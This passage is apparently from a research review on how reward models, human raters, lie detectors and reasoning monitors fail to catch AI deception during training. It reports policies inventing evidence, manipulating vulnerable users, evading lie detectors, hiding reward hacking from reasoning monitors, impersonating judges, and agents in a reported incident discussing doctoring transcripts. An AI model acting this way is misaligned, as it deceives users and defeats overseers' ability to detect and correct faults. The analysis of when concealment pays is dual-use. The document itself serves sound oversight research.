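On QuALITY, the policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and the policy's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments defended one answer throughout and supported it with plausible statistics, invented quotations or carefully selected passages from the text. Their logical mistakes also became subtler.

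Before RLHF, wrong programs on APPS typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterward, some passed all of the three to five tests a rater tried. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but raters caught the earlier program more easily because its code was divided into clear parts and they could see where it went wrong.

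Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The reward depended only on two tests, so readability did not affect it. When raters couldn't follow a program, they relied on their own simple tests, which resembled the ones the policy had trained on.

Zhang's weak tests did little measurable harm on basic Python exercises. But the APPS problems are much harder, so a model may be far more likely to pass two easy tests than to solve the problem.

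### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a natural consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the code produced much of the result.

During QuALITY training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. With the original code and the general reward model, trained policies ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A policy trained under these conditions can hardly improve its accuracy, but it can still learn to argue well.

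Chandna and colleagues repeated this experiment but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

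The original team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem.

This is a reasonable defense of the reward models. A rater with three minutes to check a long passage is in a similar position to a reward model that never sees the passage, although the rater can look up a quotation. The defense is much weaker for the policy, because raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the passage from the system that has to answer the question. A developer who noticed the cuts would normally fix them.

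The human raters did approve more wrong answers after RLHF, but the criticism undermines the claim that this happens under ordinary conditions, when the policy could also earn reward by being right. The QuALITY experiment is better understood as a test of what training does when the policy mostly can't reach correct answers, as in the hard task where most of the coding assistant's reports ended up plausibly wrong.

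Chandna and colleagues had no human raters in the repaired experiment, so we don't know whether the policy's remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, became more convincing. They did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most problems were complete, so I'd give the APPS result more weight than the QuALITY one. The main weakness of the APPS result is the reward, since a developer with 34 tests per problem would not normally train on the two easiest.

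The time limits are easier to defend for some kinds of feedback than for others. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use ratings from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each. But specialists paid to check code can take much longer than 10 minutes.

### Users who are easy to influence

Ratings from ordinary users add another problem, because some users are easier to influence than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately.

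A weakness in only 2% of users can still affect what a policy learns, because the policy can respond differently to different people. Suppose a manipulative reply earns 1 point more than an honest one from a vulnerable user and half a point less from anyone else. If the policy had to treat everyone alike, manipulating would lose it about 0.47 points on average, so training would discourage it. A policy that can tell the users apart can manipulate only the vulnerable ones, gaining the full point from each without losing anything with the rest.

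This also makes the behavior hard to find. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with vulnerable users, and roughly one sample in eight would contain none.

Williams and Carroll simulated their users, so their results show what a policy can learn from such feedback, not how many real users are vulnerable in this way. Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues. These critics accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they consider the size of the effect unknown when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

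### Stronger models and expert raters

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test people's judgments of much stronger models, or compare experts with ordinary raters. Recchia and colleagues published in 2026, but the GPT-4 model they used dates from 2023. Wen and colleagues used policies with 7 billion parameters and did not vary the skill of their raters. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment, in which people rated a model's outputs before and after RLHF, with a current leading model.

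The outcome of such a study is hard to predict. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on any given task, so raters have fewer to miss, but developers also give it harder tasks, which raters know less about. Expert raters should catch more errors in their own field, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to experts.

Catching some of the errors that raters miss takes effort more than expertise. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, although checking these texts requires no special training.

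## When a systematic error rewards concealment

Raters often miss the same kinds of fault. Whether this rewards hiding a fault depends on what kind of systematic error the raters make.

Some systematic errors reward a harmless feature or reject good work without giving a policy more reward for making a fault harder to find. This was true of the checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and the one that rejected correct answers with displayed equations.

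Hiding a fault can increase a model's reward when the evaluator penalizes the fault only if they notice it. Suppose the coding assistant's fix fails two tests. A reviewer who notices the failures will reject the report, and one who doesn't will approve it. The assistant can then get more reward by making the failures less visible, although the code is no better. If the reviewer didn't care about failed tests, or always found them, hiding them would gain nothing.

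Rejecting good work can still make this problem worse. If a reviewer turns down a working fix because the report mentions a limitation, the assistant learns to leave limitations out. The assistant isn't hiding a fault yet, because the fix works, but the same habit would hide real faults.

### What concealment depends on

When an evaluator passes faults it doesn't see, training favors hiding them only if the policy's output affects what the evaluator sees. If the testing system sends the log straight to a reviewer who reads it, a smoother report from the policy makes no difference. That effect can be partial. The programmers who rated code for Wen and colleagues could run any test they liked, but they relied on a few simple ones when a program was hard to follow.

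Concealed cheating also has to occur often enough for training to reinforce it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models training as selection among four actions: honest work, open cheating, concealed cheating, and reporting that the task is impossible. The developer then withholds the reward from any cheating that a monitor detects. If concealed cheating then earns more reward than open cheating, it eventually becomes more common, but this takes longer the rarer it was at first. A starting ratio of 1,000 open cheats to 1 concealed takes three times as long to reverse as a ratio of 10 to 1. The penalty can therefore seem to work for a while before it fails. In simulations with a learning rule that makes rare actions spread more slowly, very rare concealment didn't always spread before the run ended.

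Doing the task well has to be harder than hiding a failure. Suppose success earns 1 point, honest effort costs 0.3, and cheating and hiding it cost 0.05 each. If the monitor catches 40% of concealed cheating, concealment earns 0.5 points on average. Honest work earns 0.7 on a task the policy can certainly solve, but less if the task might be impossible. In Hochberg's model, the policy then works honestly when the chance that a task is impossible is below about 29%, and hides its cheating when the chance is higher. (The model assumes that training charges for effort. If it doesn't, a high risk of failing at honest work has much the same effect.)

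When the policy can't do the task, a systematic error rewards concealment only if concealing the failure scores higher than admitting it. Many evaluators give no reward for an admitted failure. Hochberg considers rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible, which works if the reward exceeds what concealment scores. In the example, 0.6 points would be enough. But that reward would also exceed the expected score for honest work whenever the task had more than a one-in-seven chance of being impossible, so the policy would give up on many tasks it could have solved. Checking some of the reports and withholding the reward from false ones reduces this problem.

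Finally, the error rewards omission only if the evaluator doesn't treat silence as a bad sign. A reviewer who assumes that a missing log means failed tests gives the assistant no reason to leave it out. The CUDA example from Lang and colleagues shows how strong this suspicion has to be. Suspicion of silence does little, however, against other kinds of deception, such as inventing a clean test log. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, distinguishes omission from fabrication (producing false content) and from statements that are true but misleading.

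### The break-even detection rate

Let V be the reward for an undetected fault, P the reward for a detected one, and H the reward for the best honest alternative. If the evaluator detects a share d of hidden faults at random, a hidden fault earns on average

(1 − d) × V + d × P

Setting this equal to H gives the break-even detection rate:

d = (V − H) / (V − P)

The numerator is how much more the policy earns from an undetected fault than from honesty, and the denominator is how much more it earns from an undetected fault than from a detected one. Honesty earns more on average if the evaluator detects more than this share of hidden faults. With rewards of 2 for an undetected fault, 1 for honesty and −1 for a detected fault, the break-even detection rate is one third.

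| Undetected fault (V) | Honest alternative (H) | Detected fault (P) | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Truthful answer: 1 | −1 | 33% |
| 1 | Working fix: 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | Admitted failure: 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | Admitted failure: 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | Admitted failure: 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

An assistant that can produce a working fix gains nothing by hiding a broken one, so any chance of detection gives honesty the higher expected reward. A reviewer who gives 0 to both admitted and discovered failures creates the worst incentive in the table for an assistant that can't fix the code. Hiding the failure might win approval and can't score lower than admitting it, so hiding has the higher expected reward unless detection is certain.

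Hochberg reaches a similar conclusion for impossible tasks. If cheating and hiding it take little effort, and the developer's only response to detected cheating is to withhold the reward, then only near-certain detection deters concealment. With the values in the earlier example, the break-even detection rate is 90% on impossible tasks but 20% on tasks the policy can solve with certainty. A monitor that catches 40% of concealed cheating would therefore be good enough for the solvable tasks but far too weak for the impossible ones.

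A developer who can't improve detection could raise the penalty instead. Lowering P from −1 to −8 in the table's top row reduces the break-even rate from 33% to 10%. This is the standard prescription in the economics of crime, which goes back to work by Becker in 1968. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) describes how an enforcer who hasn't committed to a fixed level of monitoring may respond to a harsher penalty by monitoring less, which cancels the deterrent effect. An AI developer who raised the penalty and then cut back on expensive checks would have the same problem.

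### Detection that depends on the form of the output

The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to detect any hidden fault. That is reasonable if the evaluator chooses outputs at random and examines them thoroughly, but wrong if it looks for particular signs of a fault.

Suppose 80% of hidden faults take a form that the evaluator always catches, and 20% take a form that it always misses. The detection rate is far above the one-third break-even, and the average hidden fault earns −0.4 points, compared with 1 for honesty. But each fault of the missed form earns 2 points. Training makes that form more common, so the detection rate falls from 80% toward zero. Changing the penalty from −1 to −100 doesn't affect the reward for the missed form, because the evaluator never applies the penalty to faults it misses.

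If the evaluator occasionally catches a form, a large enough penalty can deter it. But the required penalty grows quickly as detection becomes rarer. With V at 2 and H at 1, deterring a form that the evaluator catches 10% of the time requires a P below −8, and deterring one that it catches 1% of the time requires a P below −98.

False alarms put a firmer limit on what penalties can achieve. If the evaluator flags 2% of honest outputs and 1% of outputs with a certain kind of hidden fault, every increase in the penalty lowers the expected reward for honesty more than for hiding the fault. Hochberg shows that a penalty can remove concealment on impossible tasks only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behavior. Even then the penalty may have to be large. In one of the paper's examples, it must exceed 8.7 times the reward. A larger penalty also widens the advantage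 of concealed over open cheating, since the monitor catches open cheating more often. And the developer can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's flags, because they don't show how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

People respond to penalties in a similar way. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. When an offense carried more penalty points, drivers more often said someone else had been driving, which suggests that some were shifting the blame. The harsher penalties also deterred speeding. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points among drivers who faced both higher fines and extra points, but only slightly among those who faced higher fines alone.

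### A lie detector in the training loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment with the rewards of 2, 1 and −1. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one conversation, the assistant's instructions include a record that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information in the conversation.

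The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the conversations. It took as input the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model processed an answer. They could set the share of lies the detector caught by adjusting its threshold.

A simulated rater then compared the two answers in most of the other conversations. It represented cheap human labelers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it and an expert steps in. The rater scored an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the usual RLHF formula for turning scores into choices, it preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

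Cundy and Gleave trained some policies with GRPO, using a reward model fitted to these choices, and others directly on the choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). The detector influenced training only through the rater's choices.

The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Trained policy's answers that were lies |
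| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, often because the conversation included a claim that someone was forcing the assistant to lie. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies and matched human labels 91% of the time, so differences between the low rates may come from labeling errors.

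The policy in the top row is the clearest test of the formula. A lie with a 57% chance of detection, well above the break-even rate of one third, would earn only 0.29 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth. (Training on choices instead of points raises the break-even rate to about 38% for a reward model that can't distinguish caught lies from missed ones.) If detection had been random, the policy should have become honest. Instead, it lied almost all the time, and nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold.

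Across the GRPO runs, policies lied in more than 85% of their answers once the detection rate fell low enough. Cundy and Gleave put the switch to honesty at various detection rates between about 60% and 75%, all far above the break-even rate for random detection.

The policies probably became honest at high detection rates because the reward model had too few examples to learn which lies escaped. The 58,500 labeled pairs contained about 25,000 missed lies at a detection rate of 57%, but only about 2,900 at 95%. Deterrence can't explain the honesty, because an undetected lie was still worth more than the truth even when the detector caught 95% of lies.

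Results with a second kind of reward model support this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained this model on the actual scores so that it could learn more from each example. GRPO policies trained with it became honest only when the detection rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that a shortage of examples is a full explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to about 55%, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. But selection would produce such a jump, because training favors whichever kind of answer scores higher, and a modest change in the reward model can be enough to make lies outscore truthful answers.

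If this is right, the honest results may not last as models improve. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to learn to recognize missed lies from fewer examples. But larger models also make lie detectors more accurate, so the overall effect could be to increase or reduce honesty. Their comparison of policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

### The KL penalty and the training method

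The KL penalty made a large difference when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, around 90% of a policy's answers were undetected lies when the penalty weight was below 0.05, but the rate of lying fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave increased the weight. At a detection rate of about 91%, the weight mattered much less.

The penalty helped because it kept the policy close to a starting model that mostly told the truth, so it would not help if the starting model were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave also question whether a strong enough penalty is practical for leading models, since developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties.

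The training method mattered even more. Policies trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and changing the KL penalty had no significant effect. Their rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, without the sudden jump that occurred under GRPO.

DPO used a fixed set of answers that other models had written. The policy could learn that the rater liked lies somewhat more when the detector was weak, but it never got feedback on its own lies. Under GRPO, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those with the highest scores. This difference fits Turner's argument that training can strengthen only what a policy does. DPO is still not a complete solution, because the rater still preferred undetected lies, and methods that let the policy explore generally produce better models.

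### Random checks and false alarms

A developer could avoid the weaknesses of a detector by having experts check answers at random. Random checks give no kind of lie an advantage, as long as the experts can recognize lies. But with the rewards in this experiment, experts would have to check more than a third of the answers, or over 40,000 out of 120,000.

Cundy and Gleave compare this with a cheap detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. If one answer in ten is a lie, training the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 expert labels. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, so lying would earn more reward on average than telling the truth. The detector therefore makes much better use of expert labels, but only if the policy doesn't learn to evade it.

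Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper scheme in which any flagged answer lost points automatically, with no expert to clear the truthful ones. It worked about as well at moderate detection rates, but lying became more common again at rates between 90% and 100%. Catching that many lies required a threshold that also flagged many truthful answers, and they suspect that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the detector worked. The result is preliminary, and much of the increase could come from a single policy.

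The experiment is artificial because lies earned higher rewards only by the researchers' design. The truthful answer was always available in the conversation, so honesty was no harder than lying. The results show what policies learn when raters prefer undetected lies, but not how often real raters prefer them.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. The report looks at shortcuts, or reward hacking, which are ways of earning reward without doing the intended task. If an evaluator reads the reasoning and marks down shortcuts, a model earns less for a shortcut it writes about than for the same shortcut taken silently.

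The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who read the reasoning at the end of training could still have found most of the shortcuts. But a developer who only counted suspicious terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

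In a comparable run where the evaluator could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The size of the effect may depend on the model. Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. But the direction of the effect isn't unique to Google's models. Hochberg describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

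### Behavior and intent

These experiments show that training can make faults harder to detect. Whether the policies meant to hide anything is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how deception is defined. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reserves the word "deception" for a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* also includes behavioral deception, such as leaving out important context, which doesn't require the model to have a goal.

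The lie detector experiment provides some evidence about what the model represents as false. The detector could tell true answers from false ones very accurately using the original model's internal activity, so that activity contained some signal of the difference. There is much less evidence of a deliberate attempt to deceive. The policies saw only the conversations, and training may simply have strengthened the kinds of answers that scored well.

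Google's result is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have avoided mentioning shortcuts so it wouldn't lose reward, or it may just have lost the habit of mentioning them. As with the coding assistant, changing the monitor could help tell these apart, because a fixed habit wouldn't adapt to the new monitor before further training.

Evasion can evolve without any intent to deceive. Hochberg recounts an experiment in which Ofria tested digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and eliminated any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating while it lasted.

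In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hochberg reports that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would audit their transcripts and discussed ways to doctor the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. The agents wrote openly about the tampering in their reasoning, which is more direct evidence of a purpose than anything in the training experiments. But as Hochberg notes, the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor produced the behavior.

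## Which changes to the evaluator reduce shared errors

If random errors and blind spots are different problems, the usual fixes for random error should do little about blind spots. Studies of averaging and statistical corrections mostly support this. Fixing a blind spot usually takes information that the evaluator didn't have or didn't use.

### Averaging raters who share errors

Suppose n raters score the same output. Each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation c. The variance of their total error is nσ² from the individual raters plus n(n − 1)cσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

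variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With independent errors, this would be σ²/n. A panel of n correlated raters is therefore only as good as a smaller panel of independent ones:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

However many raters join the panel, this number stays below 1/c.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, the correlation c was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.24. The other three tasks in the table test reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

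| Task | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

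Mixing model families helped little. Each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli also tried standard ways of weighting the votes, but the consistently effective ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

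Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as panels of models. But for the three text tasks, Kohli defined the correct label as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct and the comparison can't detect it.

The formula also leaves out any bias common to all raters, which averaging doesn't reduce. Such a bias can't be detected from the correlation, because the raters' remaining errors could be independent.

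Majority votes have the same weakness. If nine reviewers each independently miss a certain fault 70% of the time, the majority approves the report 90% of the time. Rejecting a report after a single objection would catch the fault 96% of the time. However, if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of working fixes, this rule rejects 37% of them. No voting rule helps if none of the reviewers opens the test log.

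In training, averaging several judges' scores makes the reward less noisy but leaves its expected value the same as with one judge chosen at random. Averaging can still reduce the undeserved reward from a trigger phrase if the judges have different weaknesses. A phrase that fools only one of nine judges gets a ninth of the undeserved reward it would get if it fooled them all.

Averaging several verdicts from the same judge doesn't provide even this protection. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The reward for each solution was the average of eight sampled verdicts. The policy still learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic.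 Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows an evaluator's error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such corrections. The first, called the backward correction, recovers the true reward on average:

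corrected reward = (given reward − false positive rate) / J

With 20% errors of each kind, J is 0.6, so an approval counts as 1.33 and a rejection as −0.33. A correct output then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as they would under perfect scoring. However, this correction also makes the rewards noisier. At a J of 0.1, it makes the gap between an approval and a rejection ten times as large, even when the verdict is wrong.

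The second, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. It weights the verdicts so that the average update points in the same direction as it would under perfect scoring. For example, with a false negative rate of 20%, an approval could count as +0.2 and a rejection as −0.8. Correct outputs then score zero on average, and wrong ones score −J. To estimate the rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

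Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer. The correction can therefore help with systematic errors as well as random ones. But this error rejected correct answers, so a policy gains nothing by triggering it. With real verifiers, the two corrections improved on a rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on math with a related correction for reward models. On the APPS programming problems, they gained 1.5 points with one small model and 0.1 with another.

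In their basic form, these corrections only shift and rescale the rewards, so they can't change which outputs get the highest reward. For the log-skipping reviewer, who has a false positive rate of one third and a J of two thirds, the backward correction turns each approval into a 1 and each rejection into a −0.5. The reviewer still approves a broken fix whose fault shows only in the log, so that fix gets the same reward as a working one.

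The same problem explains why the forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang trained on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even though they gave it the true error rates. J is zero or negative on the questions with wrong entries, however high it is on average. A correction based on the average strengthens the push toward wrong entries as much as the push toward right ones.

El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, and they leave rates that vary by question to future work. A correction for each question would require knowing which entries in the answer key are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix the key instead. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys. Nobody has tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections against a false positive that a policy can exploit.

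### Retraining a judge on strings that fool it

Fine-tuning can stop a judge from making a particular mistake. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Li, Wu and Liu retrained the judge that had accepted empty answers. They used an automated search to find short strings that made the judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned it on those strings.

Over ten training runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs must have accounted for much of the original mean. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets.

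Retraining the judges didn't remove the weakness entirely. A new search found strings that the retrained judges still approved in 8.75% to 31% of cases, though the training runs didn't use the judge with the 31% rate. The policies in these runs evidently didn't exploit such strings enough to cause a collapse, but a longer run or a stronger policy might.

Retraining could work here because the judge had all the information it needed to detect that an empty answer was wrong. But examples of misleading reports won't help the log-skipping reviewer much if a truthful report and a misleading one can contain exactly the same words.

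### Full checks on some of the outputs

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more feedback from the same checker can't reveal the wrong answers it accepts. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, which are the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. The record of outputs, rewards and updates is therefore also the same, so a monitor that uses only this record can't detect whether the checker has accepted wrong answers.

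Therefore, no method based only on this record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because the record doesn't show which are which. But the proof makes no assumptions about what a correct answer looks like, and developers usually know something about that from outside the record, such as that an empty answer is wrong.

Moya and colleagues then added audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method pushes the policy away from errors the audits find, but removes the part of that push that would change how often the checker accepts answers.

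Researchers tested auditing on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

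A quarter was probably enough because the policy cheated mainly by copying the hint. Auditing one copied answer therefore also discouraged the others. Audits should generalize less well to errors that have no trick in common, like the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment.

Random checks can also work without a special training method. Take the reviewer who gives working fixes 0.9 on average and plausible but wrong reports 1. If an expert fully checks a random share a of the reports and corrects their rewards to 1 for working fixes and 0 for wrong reports, working fixes earn 0.9 + 0.1a on average and plausible but wrong reports earn 1 − a. Working fixes earn more once the expert checks just over 9% of reports. The checks have to be random because a policy can learn to evade a detector that chooses which reports to check, as it did with the lie detector.

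In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap and costly labels. They trained Llama-3 8B to answer two-choice questions, first on labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They assumed that each label from the smaller model cost $0.10 and each correct label cost $1.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
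| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix spends roughly half the money on each kind of label. Once the model has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, correct labels are worth their higher price. The experiment probably understates the value of correct labels in reinforcement learning, because a classifier, unlike a policy, can't produce more of the cases that the cheap labels get wrong.

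Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The model's uncertainty is a poor way to find an evaluator's consistent mistakes, because the model can learn to make those mistakes confidently.

Using disagreement between evaluators to decide what to check has a similar limit. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Checking all 681 would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but none of the 29 items on which all nine judges chose the same wrong label. These shared errors would matter more in training, because a policy that learned to produce such cases would never trigger a check.

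Targeted labels can still be worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded a policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose carefully which problems to label, but not when they chose at random.

A developer also has to decide whether to recheck approvals or rejections. In one scheme that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower. But rechecking rejections cannot catch wrong answers that the first checker accepted.

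### Training a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tried giving the judge more information. They trained the same policy in two roles, with one copy solving the problem and the other arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge read both, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that the solver did not get.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

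The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

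A critic helps if it can point to a fault that the judge can confirm. Everything in a math solution is on the page, so the judge can check an objection against the text. A critic that reports two failures in a test log is much less useful to a judge who can't open the log. Kenton and colleagues tested only math and consider it an open question whether the benefits carry over to tasks with no clear right answer.

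### Waiting for the consequences

A reviewer could instead wait a week before scoring a fix, to see whether anything breaks. Some faults that were invisible in the report would then be obvious.

The later score will also have errors. Suppose 60% of the plausibly wrong fixes cause a visible failure within the week, and the reviewer blames 10% of the working fixes for failures they didn't cause. Working fixes then score 0.9 on average and plausibly wrong ones score 0.4, so J for telling the two apart rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the reviewer now makes some new mistakes about working fixes. More data will average out these new mistakes if they are unrelated to anything the assistant does.

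Waiting is less useful if the 40% of faults that escape have something in common. An assistant could learn to write fixes that fail only after the week ends, or only in situations that nobody monitors. The delay also slows training, and a serious fault may do damage before the reviewer sees it.

### Debate that allows for human error

Irving assumes that people will be systematically wrong about some questions and that nobody knows which ones. In the form of debate he considers, Alice tries to convince a judge that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. They break the argument into smaller questions and ask people to answer some of these.

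Irving's proposal gives Bob the extra power to reject some questions. Before the debate, he chooses a rule that picks them out, which may cover at most a small share ε (epsilon) of all questions. If the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice claims that a software patch is safe, and her whole case depends on one person's judgment of one function. Bob can reject the question about that function and win. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an argument that would hold despite any set of errors within the limit, for instance because several separate lines of evidence support it. If Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. The guarantee is less clear for realistic debaters, and Irving reports no experiments.

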